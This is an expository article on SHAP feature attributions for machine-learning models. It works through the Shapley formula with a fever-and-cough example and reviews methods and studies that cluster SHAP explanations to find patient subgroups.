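# Clustering SHAP explanations and analysing SHAP interactions to understand a model

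## SHAP values and the table of explanations they produce

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) explains the individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It splits the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction into a contribution from each input. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which had more than 29,000 citations by October 2025.

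A SHAP explanation covers one prediction, so understanding how a model behaves in general requires computing explanations for many predictions and looking for patterns among them. The two established ways to do this are clustering, which groups predictions that have similar explanations, and interaction analysis, which measures how much the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Both depend on how SHAP values are defined, including some choices that users often leave unstated.

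Here, a prediction model is a function $f$ that takes a list of inputs and returns a number, such as a risk score. Each input, like age or blood pressure, is called a feature. An instance is one complete set of feature values, usually one person's record. We write $x$ for the instance whose prediction we want to explain and $M$ for the number of features.

### Averaging over orders

SHAP values are based on the Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a way to divide a group's joint earnings among its members. What a member adds depends on who is already there, so the method has members join one at a time and credits each with the rise in earnings when they join. A member's Shapley value is the average of these credits over every possible order of joining.

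In SHAP the features take the place of the members, and a feature "joins" when its value becomes known. This requires a value function $v(S)$, a rule for what the model is taken to output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With no features known, $v(\emptyset)$ is the average prediction. With all of them known, $v$ equals the actual prediction $f(x)$. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is then

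$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R) \right]$$

where $R$ runs over all $M!$ orders of the features and $P_i^R$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in order $R$. Many orders put the same set $S$ ahead of $i$: there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before it and $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it. Collecting these gives the more common form of the same formula:

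$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features. The sum needs $v$ for each of the $2^M$ subsets, which is over a million at 20 features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and put the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 features. With more features, users sample orders or subsets, or use a faster exact algorithm that works only for models built from decision trees.

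### A model with two symptoms

An example from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates the formula. A model outputs a disease risk of 80 if a patient has both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. All four combinations of symptoms are equally likely, so the average output is 20.

For a patient with both symptoms, $v$ is 40 if only the fever is known, because a patient with a fever has a cough half the time. Likewise, $v$ is 40 if only the cough is known. If fever is added first, it raises the value from 20 to 40, and cough then raises it from 40 to 80, so fever contributes 20 points and cough contributes 40. In the opposite order, cough contributes 20 and fever 40. Averaging the two orders gives each symptom 30 points, which add to the starting value of 20 to give the prediction of 80.

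For a patient with fever but no cough, the prediction is 0. When fever comes first, it raises the value from 20 to 40, and the absence of cough then lowers it to 0, so fever gets a credit of 20 and cough gets −40. When cough comes first, its absence lowers the value from 20 to 0 and the fever then changes nothing, so fever gets 0 and cough gets −20. The averages are 10 for fever and −30 for cough. For a patient with cough but no fever, the averages are swapped, with −30 for fever and 10 for cough. For a patient with neither symptom, the first feature lowers the value from 20 to 0 and the second doesn't change it, so each feature averages −10.

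For the patient with only a fever, the fever has a SHAP value of +10 points, although the model's output is 0 and would also be 0 without the fever. The 10 points come from the order in which the fever is revealed before the cough, because a fever raises the expected risk while the cough is still unknown. A SHAP value averages over states of partial knowledge, so it can differ from the effect of changing that one feature for that patient.

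Lundberg, Erion and Lee also showed this tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 extra points of a patient with both symptoms between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. This is modest evidence that the formula matches intuition in a case with an obvious symmetry.

### The properties behind the formula

The usual argument for SHAP rests on three properties that an explanation should have. *Local accuracy* requires the average prediction plus all the SHAP values to equal $f(x)$. *Missingness* requires that a feature absent from the input gets no credit. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) later restated missingness to cover any feature that never changes the value function. *Consistency* requires that if a feature adds at least as much to the value function in a new model as in an old one, whichever other features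 are already known, its SHAP value does not fall.

Consistency is the property that simpler methods tend to break. Suppose a second model equals the first plus 10 points whenever the patient has a cough. The average output becomes 25, and a patient with both symptoms scores 90. The SHAP value of cough for that patient rises from 30 to 35, and fever stays at 30. An older heuristic by Ando Saabas follows the patient's path down the decision tree once and credits each change in the expected output to the feature at that split. The first model's tree splits on fever and then on cough, so cough gets 40. The second model relies more on cough, so its tree splits on cough first, yet the credit for cough drops to 25.

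Lundberg and Lee stated that only one additive explanation, the Shapley value, satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Their theorem relied on a 1985 result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young, which also assumed symmetry, meaning that two members who add the same amount to every group must get the same share. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) disproved Lundberg and Lee's claim that symmetry follows from consistency. Its counterexample is a rule that always uses one fixed order of the features, which satisfies all three properties but not symmetry. If two interchangeable features are worth 1 each alone and 3 together, this rule gives one of them 2 and the other 1, while the Shapley value gives each 1.5. Van Batenburg then proved uniqueness with symmetry added and the conditions restricted to features present in the input.

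This repair does not change ordinary SHAP values, and few people would object to symmetry. A larger limit is that the theorem specifies how to divide $v$ among the features but not which value function $v$ to use.

### Two value functions

The *conditional* value function averages the model's output over instances that resemble $x$ on the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

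The *interventional* one fixes the known features at their values in $x$ and fills in the remaining features, $\bar S$, from the data at large, ignoring any link between the two groups:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

When features are correlated, knowing one feature's value changes what we expect the others to be. Conditional SHAP values credit the known feature with the effect of that change on the prediction. Interventional SHAP values ignore the correlation and credit a feature only with the effect of its own value on the model's output.

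In the fever-and-cough example, the symptoms are independent and the two forms agree. Now suppose that fever and cough always occur together, in half of all patients, and that a model outputs 80 for patients with fever and 0 for everyone else, whether or not they have a cough. The average output is 40. For a patient with both symptoms, the interventional form gives all 40 extra points to fever. The conditional form gives 20 to each symptom, even though the model doesn't use cough, because knowing about either symptom reveals the other.

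The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using US health-survey records of 25,535 people. They then computed SHAP values for these four features and for body mass index, which the model did not use. The interventional values for body mass index were zero, but its conditional values were nonzero because it correlates with features that the model does use.

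Conditional SHAP values can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use if it is correlated with one the model does use. Whether that is an error depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response driven by 40 genes out of 1,000, trained a sparse linear model on it, and ranked the genes by average SHAP magnitude. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes, since the sparse model left out some genes that carried the same information as ones it used. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average and recorded the fall in predicted risk. The interventional ranking did much better on this test, but that was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the change the test measures. Judging from the formulas,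 their conclusion still seems right that interventional values describe the model alone, while conditional values also reflect correlations in the data.

A drawback of the interventional form is that it combines values from different instances, so it can give the model inputs that could never occur. In the example where fever and cough always go together, it could create a patient with fever and no cough. The model's output for such a patient still counts towards the SHAP values, although no training data constrained that output.

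For tree models, the 2019 software of Lundberg and colleagues used a *path-dependent* value function by default. It follows the branch that $x$ takes at a split on a known feature, and averages both branches at a split on an unknown feature, weighted by how many training instances went down each. This was meant to estimate the conditional form with little computation. But *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out that using these weights implicitly assumes the splitting features are independent of the rest, so the estimate can be wrong when they are not. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that path-dependent values can also depend on how a tree is built, even when its outputs are the same. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), two trees with identical predictions give path-dependent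 values of opposite sign for the same feature. Sarpong and Commey recommend that any study reporting Shapley attributions name the value function it used.

### The SHAP matrix and its usual summary

Explaining every instance in a dataset produces the SHAP matrix, a table with one row per instance and one column per feature. The last two columns of the table below are the full SHAP matrix for the original fever-and-cough model.

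| Patient | Model output | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Fever only | 0 | 10 | −30 |
| Cough only | 0 | −30 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Adding the values in a row to the average of 20 gives that patient's prediction. A real matrix may have thousands of rows, so analysts usually condense it by taking the mean absolute value of each column and plotting the results as a bar chart of feature importance. The plain mean is no use here because each column averages to zero. In the example, both bars have height 20.

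A model that adds 40 points for each symptom outputs 80, 40, 40 and 0. The average is 40, and every SHAP value is either 20 or −20, so both bars again have height 20. The bar chart is identical to the previous model's, even though that model responds only to the combination of symptoms and this one treats them separately.

The chart doesn't show direction, since a bar has the same height whether a high value of the feature raises the prediction or lowers it. It also doesn't distinguish rare, large effects from common, small ones. Suppose an abnormal test result adds 50 points to a patient's predicted risk and occurs in one patient in a hundred, independently of everything else. Its SHAP value is 49.5 for that patient and −0.5 for the other ninety-nine. The mean absolute value is 0.99, so the bar is the same height as for a feature that moves every prediction up or down by 0.99.

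In 2019 Lundberg and colleagues found that, in a mortality model trained on 14,407 people and 79 features, many medical measurements had low average importance but contributed heavily to the predicted risk of a few individuals. These rare effects nearly all raised the predicted risk. To show the rare effects and their direction, which average importance hides, they used a summary plot. It gives each feature its own line and places a dot on it for every person, positioned by SHAP value and coloured by the value of the feature.

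The plot does not show which contributions occur together. A person's dots on different lines are not connected, so shuffling the people separately on each line would give the same plot. In the fever-and-cough matrix, that shuffling would lose the fact that a SHAP value of 30 for fever always comes with 30 for cough, and 10 for fever with −30 for cough. Clustering keeps this information by comparing whole rows, so it groups patients when the same features drive their predictions in the same direction. Interaction analysis starts from the fact that two patients with the same fever get different SHAP values for it, 30 and 10, even though they differ only in the cough.

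## How explanations are grouped into clusters

Supervised clustering groups instances by their SHAP values instead of their raw feature values. An analyst trains a model, computes the SHAP matrix, and runs an ordinary clustering algorithm on its rows. The method is called "supervised" because the model is trained on known outcomes, although the clustering algorithm is not given any predefined groups.

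Lundberg and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 and gave two reasons for it. First, a clustering algorithm needs a distance between instances, and raw features come in different units. It isn't obvious, for example, whether ten years of age is a bigger difference than ten kilograms of weight. SHAP values all have the units of the model's output, so a difference of 5 means the same in every column. Second, raw features count towards the distance even if they have nothing to do with the outcome. If the model ignores a feature, its SHAP value is zero for every instance, so it doesn't affect the distance.

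The second reason holds exactly for interventional SHAP values. With conditional SHAP values, a feature the model doesn't use still contributes to the distance between explanations if it correlates with one the model does use.

### Distances between explanations

The four rows of the fever-and-cough matrix, with the fever value first, are (30, 30), (10, −30), (−30, 10) and (−10, −10). The Euclidean distance between two rows is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The rows for the patient with both symptoms and the patient with only a fever differ by 20 for fever and 60 for cough, so the distance between them is √(400 + 3600) ≈ 63.2.

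| | Fever and cough | Fever only | Cough only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 56.6 |
| Fever only | 63.2 | 0 | 56.6 | 28.3 |
| Cough only | 63.2 | 56.6 | 0 | 28.3 |
| Neither | 56.6 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 0 |

Three of these patients have an output of 0, but their explanations are well apart. The explanations for the fever-only and cough-only patients are 56.6 apart. The 80-point difference in output between the patient with both symptoms and the patient with neither corresponds to the same distance between their explanations.

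Two patients with different outputs can't have the same explanation, because each patient's SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. With $M$ features, if two outputs differ by $d$, the Euclidean distance between their explanations is at least $d/\sqrt{M}$. Here, with two features and an output difference of 80, that minimum is $80/\sqrt{2} \approx 56.6$. Patients with nearby explanations therefore have similar outputs. The converse doesn't hold, so clustering can find groups of patients who get the same prediction from different feature contributions.

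Even with common units, the distance between two explanations depends on the metric. In the earlier example, fever and cough always occur together and the model uses only fever. Interventional SHAP gives a sick patient the values (40, 0) and a healthy patient (−40, 0), which are 80 apart in Euclidean distance. Conditional SHAP gives them (20, 20) and (−20, −20), which are 56.6 apart. Euclidean distance shrinks when several features share the credit for one effect. Adding up the absolute differences instead gives 80 in both cases.

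### Preparing the SHAP matrix

The first choice is which instances to explain. A model partly memorises the noise in its training data, and SHAP values for training instances include the memorised part. Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, avoid this by cross-validation. They divide the data into several parts and explain each part with a model trained on the others. They repeat this with new random divisions and average the SHAP values. Each instance's values therefore come from models that were not trained on it, but the averages don't describe any single model. This suits a researcher who wants to learn about the instances themselves, such as patients. Someone who wants to understand one particular model should explain that model, preferably on data held out from its training.

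*Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning* (Zheng, Allam and colleagues, 2026) instead fits clusters to the SHAP values of the training set. This gives a fixed rule that assigns any patient's explanation to a cluster, so new patients can be placed without clustering again.

Lin and Fukuyama also check the model's accuracy on unseen data and take good accuracy as a sign that the explanations are reliable. Accuracy matters for conclusions about the people in the data, but conclusions about the model don't require it, since SHAP values describe an inaccurate model just as well as an accurate one.

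If a model outputs a probability $p$, the analyst must also choose whether to explain $p$ itself or its log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. In log-odds, a rise from 1% to 2% is as large as a rise from 50% to about 67%, while in probability the second rise is 17 times the first. Log-odds therefore spread out low-risk people whose probabilities are close together. Many tree models add up their trees in log-odds, and Lin and Fukuyama use that scale, as does the 2018 census example of Lundberg and colleagues. Log-odds are convenient, but a hospital that acts on differences in probability may find that its clusters separate patients whose risks are all negligible.

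A model with more than two possible outcomes has one set of SHAP values per outcome. Lin and Fukuyama place these sets side by side, so with 39 features and three diagnoses, each patient has a row of 117 numbers.

Some analysts rescale the columns before clustering. *SHAP and LIME* (Gramegna and Giudici, 2021) used a distance that adjusts for each column's standard deviation to cluster explanations of company defaults. Rescaling is standard practice with raw data, but here it greatly weakens the second reason for using SHAP values. In the fever-and-cough matrix, the fever column has a standard deviation of 22.4, so the largest difference between two patients falls from 60 points to 2.7 after rescaling. Suppose the model had a third feature that raised half of the predictions by 1 point and lowered the rest by 1. Its standard deviation would be 1, so its largest difference would still be 2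 after rescaling, and it would count almost as much as fever despite hardly affecting the predictions. Not rescaling seems the better default unless the analyst wants to find groups with small effects.

### Clustering algorithms and the number of clusters

Hierarchical clustering starts with every instance in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one remains. This produces a tree that the analyst can cut at any level. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues used it to cluster the explanations for 2,000 people from a census dataset, with a model that predicted whether each person earned at least $50,000 a year. They then ordered the explanations by their position in the tree, which placed similar explanations next to each other.

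The algorithm needs a rule for the distance between two clusters, such as the average distance between their members. Using that rule on the fever-and-cough tree's explanations for one patient of each kind, the algorithm first merges the patient with neither symptom and one of the single-symptom patients, at a distance of 28.3. The other single-symptom patient joins at 42.4, and the patient with both symptoms joins last, at 61.0. The fever-only and cough-only patients tie for the first merge, so the algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily. It never undoes a merge, so an arbitrary early choice remains in the final cluster tree. It also usually needs the distance between every pair of instances, or about 104 million distances for the 14,407 people in the mortality data.

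The analyst must choose the number of clusters, $k$, before running k-means. The algorithm places $k$ centres, assigns each instance to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its instances, and repeats until nothing changes. This is fast, but it works best when the clusters are roughly round and similar in size. Every instance must join a cluster, however unusual its explanation, and different starting centres can give different answers. *SHAPclust* (R Documentation) runs k-means on SHAP values and makes four clusters by default, even if the values don't form any distinct groups.

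HDBSCAN finds dense regions separated by sparse ones. It measures how crowded each instance's neighbourhood is, then tracks which groups hold together as the required density rises. It keeps the groups that last over a wide range of densities and labels the remaining instances as noise. The user sets a minimum cluster size but not the number of clusters, and the clusters can have any shape. The method assumes that meaningful groups are dense. If explanations vary gradually from one type to another, there may be no sparse region to separate them.

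Analysts often use the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters. For one instance, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which is close to 1 when the instance is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and negative when it is closer to another cluster. Gramegna and Giudici tried two to nine clusters and got the highest average score with two, which they considered natural for a model that predicts default or no default. But these two clusters may simply separate firms with high predicted risk from those with low predicted risk, which the predictions alone could have done. Zheng and colleagues chose four clusters using numerical measures and advice from physicians.

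The numerical measures rarely determine how many clusters there are. Lin and Fukuyama simulated data with three classes, one of which could arise in two ways, so there were four groups to find. HDBSCAN found four, and a finer setting split one of them by a feature with a minor effect. They take this as evidence that the method can detect small differences without losing the main pattern. It also means that four and five clusters were both defensible, even in a simulation where the true groups were known.

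The choice of algorithm can matter as much as the number of clusters. *Multi-method phenotyping of Long COVID patients using high-dimensional symptom data* compared several algorithms on 162 reported symptoms and found that the clusters changed considerably between algorithms, because patients varied smoothly instead of forming separate types. That study clustered raw symptoms. SHAP values could form sharper groups or vary just as smoothly, so it's worth running at least two algorithms on the same SHAP matrix.

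### UMAP followed by HDBSCAN

A SHAP matrix can have hundreds of columns, which makes density hard to estimate because the distances between instances tend to become similar. One way around this is to compress the matrix to a few dimensions before clustering. Cooper and colleagues (2021) did this in *Supervised Clustering for Subgroup Discovery*, using self-reported symptoms from 2,479 people who had tested positive for COVID-19. According to Zheng and colleagues, the pipeline trains a model with XGBoost (which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones), computes SHAP values, compresses them with UMAP, and clusters the result with HDBSCAN. Cooper and colleagues found 16 symptom presentations, which simple decision rules could tell apart.

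The meaning of such clusters depends on what the model predicts. Ortom's *Making useful clusters using SHAP values* (2022) summarises a later article by Cooper in which the model predicts whether a person has COVID-19. Clusters of infected people then group them by which symptoms raised their predicted chance of infection. A symptom that is equally common in other illnesses would hardly affect the clusters, even if it troubles many patients.

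The simple decision rules are encouraging, but they are simple partly because of the data. If each symptom is recorded as present or absent, patients with the same symptoms get the same SHAP values, so explanations can only fall on a limited set of points. In the fever-and-cough example there are four points, and a rule with two conditions picks out each one. Simple rules would be more surprising for a model that used continuous measurements.

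UMAP finds each instance's nearest neighbours and then arranges the points, usually in two dimensions, so that neighbours stay close together. Lin and Fukuyama favour it for finding clusters because it prioritises this local structure. However, this makes larger distances unreliable, so the width of a gap between two groups on the map is a poor measure of how different their explanations are. UMAP also measures closeness relative to each point's own neighbourhood, which tends to make tight groups and loose groups look equally dense. It can break a continuous cloud into separate islands, especially when the number of neighbours is set low, and the map can change with the random starting point. HDBSCAN then searches for dense regions on a map whose densities UMAP has altered, so a clean separation on the map is weak evidence of a separation in the SHAP matrix.

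Principal component analysis, an older method, carries less of this risk. It finds the directions in which the rows vary most and projects the data onto them. Lundberg and colleagues applied it in 2019 to the explanations of a kidney disease model with 333 features, and two directions were enough to show two main categories of risk factor. The projection can bring distant points together but cannot push points apart, so any gap on the plot is a real gap in the SHAP matrix. Another option is to cluster the SHAP values themselves and use the map only to display the result. Zheng and colleagues do this with t-SNE, a method similar to UMAP, so any distortion affects what readers see but not which cluster a patient belongs to.

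### Describing a cluster

After finding clusters, an analyst has to work out what the members of each cluster have in common. The first step is usually to average the SHAP values within each cluster and show them in a waterfall plot, which starts at the model's average prediction and adds one feature's contribution at a time until it reaches the cluster's average prediction. For models with several outcomes, Lin and Fukuyama replace the bars with a path through a space with one dimension per outcome, then draw the path in two dimensions. They also compare the clusters' raw feature values, because a SHAP value shows how much a feature contributed but not whether the feature's value was high or low.

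A cluster's average SHAP values can misrepresent its members. If the algorithm groups the three patients in the fever-and-cough example whose output is 0, their average SHAP values are −10 for fever and −10 for cough. The patient with neither symptom has these same values, but for each of the other two, one symptom raised the expected risk and the absence of the other lowered it. Showing the spread of SHAP values within each cluster, or a few individual patients, would reveal this difference.

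### The R-squared curve

To compare SHAP values with other inputs to clustering, Lundberg and colleagues introduced a score in 2018 that measures how much of the variation in model output survives as clusters merge. Replace each instance's output with the average output of its cluster. The score is then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - \bar f_{c(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - \bar f\right)^2}$$

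where $\bar f_{c(i)}$ is the average output in the cluster of instance $i$ and $\bar f$ is the average over all instances. With every instance in its own cluster, $R^2$ is 1. With a single cluster it is 0. Plotting $R^2$ at each step of a hierarchical clustering gives a curve, and a good input should keep the curve high until few clusters remain.

Lundberg and colleagues compared SHAP values with the older Saabas values, which use only one ordering of the features. They tested both on the census model and on a second model that predicted cognitive scores in an Alzheimer's study from 200 measures of gene activity. SHAP values gave the higher curve on both datasets, by a larger margin on the Alzheimer's data. They plotted curves for one model per dataset and did not report how much the gap would vary if they retrained the models.

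The fever-and-cough tree shows how such a gap can arise. With SHAP values, the three patients with an output of 0 merge first, so $R^2$ stays at 1 until the last merge. The Saabas values, written as (fever, cough), are (20, 40) for the patient with both symptoms, (20, −40) for fever only, and (−20, 0) for cough only and for neither. The last two patients have identical explanations, so they merge first. The other two are then each 56.6 from this pair. If the algorithm breaks the tie by adding the patient with both symptoms, $R^2$ drops to 0.11 while two clusters remain.

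*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) later compared SHAP with LIME, which explains a prediction using the weights of a simple model, often a linear one, fitted to the complex model's outputs near the instance. The paper ran k-means on explanations of a census income classifier and computed $R^2$ for different numbers of clusters. SHAP values, estimated by sampling, reached a high $R^2$ with very few clusters, whereas LIME weights and raw features needed more clusters.

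Gramegna and Giudici compared SHAP and LIME by how compact and well separated the clusters of their explanations were. They trained an XGBoost model on about 139,000 records of Italian small and medium-sized companies, of which 27,200 were defaults, and explained its predictions for the held-out 30% of records. With k-means, the average silhouette was 0.370 for SHAP and 0.143 for LIME. The Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within clusters to the distance between them (lower is better), was 1.126 for SHAP and 2.325 for LIME. A second clustering algorithm gave almost the same figures. They also trained new models to predict default from the explanations alone. These ranked a defaulting company above a non-defaulting one 86.4% of the time using SHAP values and 83.9% of the time using LIME weights.

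SHAP performed best in all of these comparisons, but part of its advantage over LIME follows from its definition. Similar SHAP values guarantee similar outputs, and a model that predicts default from SHAP values can recover the original prediction by adding them. LIME weights don't have to add up to the prediction. Because Saabas values also add up to the prediction, the 2018 comparison is a fairer test of how the two methods divide it among the features.

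A more basic problem is that $R^2$ measures only the outputs. For any number of clusters, the highest possible $R^2$ comes from sorting the instances by predicted score and cutting the list at the best places, which requires no explanations. The other model from the previous section adds 40 points for each symptom and outputs 80, 40, 40 and 0. Sorting by score groups the fever-only and cough-only patients, who both score 40, and gives three clusters with an $R^2$ of 1. Making three clusters from the SHAP values separates these two patients, because their SHAP values are 56.6 apart but only 40 from those of either other patient. It instead merges one of them with a patient who has both symptoms or neither, which lowers $R^2$ to 0.75.

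The same formula can measure how much of the variation in the SHAP matrix a grouping preserves, using squared distances between rows instead of squared differences in output. The three SHAP clusters preserve 75% of the variation, and the three score groups preserve 50%. Reporting both figures, with the score groups as the baseline, shows whether the clusters contain any information beyond the model's ranking.

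## What clusters of explanations have shown

A feature ranking gives one list for a whole dataset. Clustering the explanations is worth the extra effort if it reveals something the list leaves out, such as groups of people who have the same predicted risk for different reasons.

### Early examples

Lundberg and colleagues clustered the explanations of 2,000 people in the census data, and a year later they did the same for the mortality model. Its data came from a US survey that examined people between 1971 and 1974, and 4,785 of the 14,407 people had died by 1992. They plotted the explanations as a heatmap with one column per person and one row per feature. The sorted heatmap showed many groups of people who had a similar risk of death for similar reasons.

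A ranking averages over everyone, so it can't show such groups. But a sorted heatmap is weak evidence that the groups are distinct. Hierarchical clustering places similar rows together in any dataset, so even random numbers form some blocks. The heatmap also can't show whether the same groups would appear in another sample of people.

The kidney disease model predicted whether a patient would reach end-stage disease within four years, using data from 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients. Principal component analysis of its SHAP values gave two main directions of risk. One corresponded to creatinine in the blood, which rises when the kidneys filter less, and the other to the ratio of protein to creatinine in the urine, which rises when the kidneys leak protein. Many other features aligned with the same two directions. The same analysis of the raw features was much harder to interpret.

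Part of this result follows from the ranking, because principal component analysis gives most weight to the columns that vary most, and those usually belong to the features with the tallest bars. The plot also shows that the two kinds of risk vary separately, so a patient can be high on one and low on the other. If the two SHAP values had always risen together, the bars would have looked the same, but the plot would have had one main direction. Lundberg and colleagues note that the result agrees with clinical advice to measure both.

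### Tests with a known answer

To check whether clusters of explanations match real groups, researchers need data with known groups. In *Clusters in Explanation Space*, Schulz, Verma and colleagues (2019) started from datasets with several known classes and merged the classes into two. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to tell the two merged classes apart, without giving it the original classes. They then clustered the model's SHAP values and compared the clusters with the original classes.

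They used four datasets:

- a synthetic set with 16 classes and 50 features
- 70,000 small pictures of ten kinds of clothing
- brain scans of 10,000 people, whom they divided into quarters by age
- gene activity in tumours from 8,500 people, with six immune subtypes

For the brain scans, they merged the youngest and oldest quarters into one class and the middle two into the other. In the other datasets, they merged three of the original classes into one class and the rest into the other.

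The table shows how well hierarchical clustering recovered the original classes. The score is adjusted mutual information, which is 0 when the match is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Data | Raw features | SHAP values | Raw features after t-SNE | SHAP values after t-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Clothing | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Brain scans | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
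| Tumours | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

The tumour model learned only to separate three subtypes from the other three, yet its explanations matched the individual subtypes far better than the 60,498 raw gene measurements did. This is probably because the model uses different genes to recognise each subtype within a merged class, so patients with different subtypes get different explanations.

The brain scans gave a much weaker result, even though one merged class combined the youngest people with the oldest. So two subgroups can really differ without forming separate clusters. Schulz and colleagues don't report how accurate their models were, so the age model may not have learned the difference.

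The comparison also favours SHAP values because they carry information from the merged labels, which the raw features lack with or without t-SNE. In the synthetic data, the classes differ along only four dimensions, so much of the distance between two raw instances is noise. Dropping the unimportant features, which requires only a feature ranking, might have reduced the difference in results. Schulz and colleagues did not test raw features weighted by importance, so their results don't show how much the clusters add to a ranking.

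Clustering explanations would miss some subtypes even if the model were accurate. Suppose two forms of a disease respond to different drugs but differ from the healthy state in the same way. A model does not need to distinguish the two forms to separate sick people from healthy ones, so its explanations for both forms will be alike.

Lin and Fukuyama built their simulation so that the raw data had no clusters to find. They drew 1,500 points evenly from the range −5 to 5 on each of ten features. Three classes competed for each point. The third class had a fixed score of 0, and the scores of the other two were

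$$f_1 = 4x_1x_2 + 4x_1 + 4x_2 + \dots \qquad f_2 = 4x_1x_2 - 4x_1 - 4x_2 + \dots$$

where the dots stand for small random effects of the other eight features. The higher a class's score, the more likely the point was to belong to it. Leaving out those small effects, a point with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 3$ has scores of 60 and 12, so it almost certainly belongs to class 1. If both values are −3, the scores swap and the point belongs to class 2. If one value is 3 and the other −3, both scores are −36 and the point belongs to class 3, whichever of the two is positive. Class 3 therefore has two opposite routes leading to it.

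The trained model classified 90% of 450 held-out points correctly. A UMAP plot of the raw data showed no groups, but the SHAP values formed four clusters, which matched the four combinations of signs. Class 3 split into two clusters, one for each combination of signs that leads to it. These clusters resemble the fever-only and cough-only patients, who get the same output but have mirrored explanations.

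The bar chart of average SHAP magnitudes correctly ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ highest, but it did not show that class 3 had two routes. An analyst could have found both routes without clustering by plotting $x_1$ against $x_2$ and colouring the points by predicted class. Clustering has a clearer advantage when the routes depend on more features than fit on one plot.

Lin and Fukuyama's multi-class waterfall plot draws each cluster's average explanation as a path, with one segment per feature. A segment's direction shows which classes the feature favours, and its length shows by how much. Clusters that reach the same prediction by different routes have paths that take different turns but end near each other. When there are too many classes to give each its own axis on a flat page, the analyst can plot only two, which suits a comparison between them, or project the paths onto their first two principal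 components. The projection keeps some information about every class, but its axes no longer stand for single classes.

### Groups of patients

Lin and Fukuyama then applied the same steps to 2,422 people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running study of ageing and dementia. Their model used 39 features to predict whether a person was cognitively normal, had mild cognitive impairment or had Alzheimer's disease. It was correct for 93% of 727 held-out patients. The SHAP values formed seven clusters. Two consisted mainly of cognitively normal people, two of people with mild impairment and three of people with Alzheimer's.

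The model's average predictions for two of the Alzheimer's clusters were almost identical, but it relied mainly on a different test in each. In the first cluster, the Clinical Dementia Rating, which comes from interviews with the patient and a carer, added an average of 1.91 to the model's score for Alzheimer's. The Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking, added 0.22. In the second cluster, the rating added 0.57 and the examination 1.21. The overall ranking put the rating well ahead of every other feature, so it did not show that the examination mattered more in the second cluster.

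Lin and Fukuyama suggest that the best treatment may differ between these two groups, but their data don't show this. Doctors use both tests to assess dementia, so the two clusters may differ only in which test detected the disease. Lin and Fukuyama also suggest that the rating indicates which people with mild impairment are at risk of Alzheimer's, because it separates a cluster that includes some normal people from one that includes some Alzheimer's patients. Their model predicts a diagnosis, not later decline, so they would need to follow the patients over time to test this. They report no measure of how distinct or stable the seven clusters are.

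On the map of raw features, the normal people fell into two groups according to how many copies they had of APOE e4, a gene variant associated with Alzheimer's. In the SHAP values they formed a single cluster, because the number of copies contributed about the same to both groups' predictions. The single cluster is the right result for studying how the model makes predictions, though a geneticist would want the raw grouping.

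*Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* (Schulte-Althoff, Krappen and colleagues, 2026) reported more checks and used records from a much larger group, 932,102 patients at a German university hospital. Of these, 10,443 had a recorded fall during their stay. The model ranked a patient who fell above one who didn't about 95% of the time on held-out data. It raised an alert when a patient's predicted risk was at least 8%.

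They took a random sample of 3,016 patients from the development data who had fallen and whom the model had flagged. They ran k-means on these patients' SHAP values, without rescaling the columns, and chose nine clusters after comparing every number from 4 to 14. They then assigned each of the 9,139 held-out patients who triggered an alert to the nearest cluster centre and counted the falls in each group.

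The average silhouette was only 0.155, so patients were typically about 15% closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. But the clusters were fairly stable. When Schulte-Althoff and colleagues repeated the clustering on 100 random resamples of the fallers, the average adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings agree, was 0.856 (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match).

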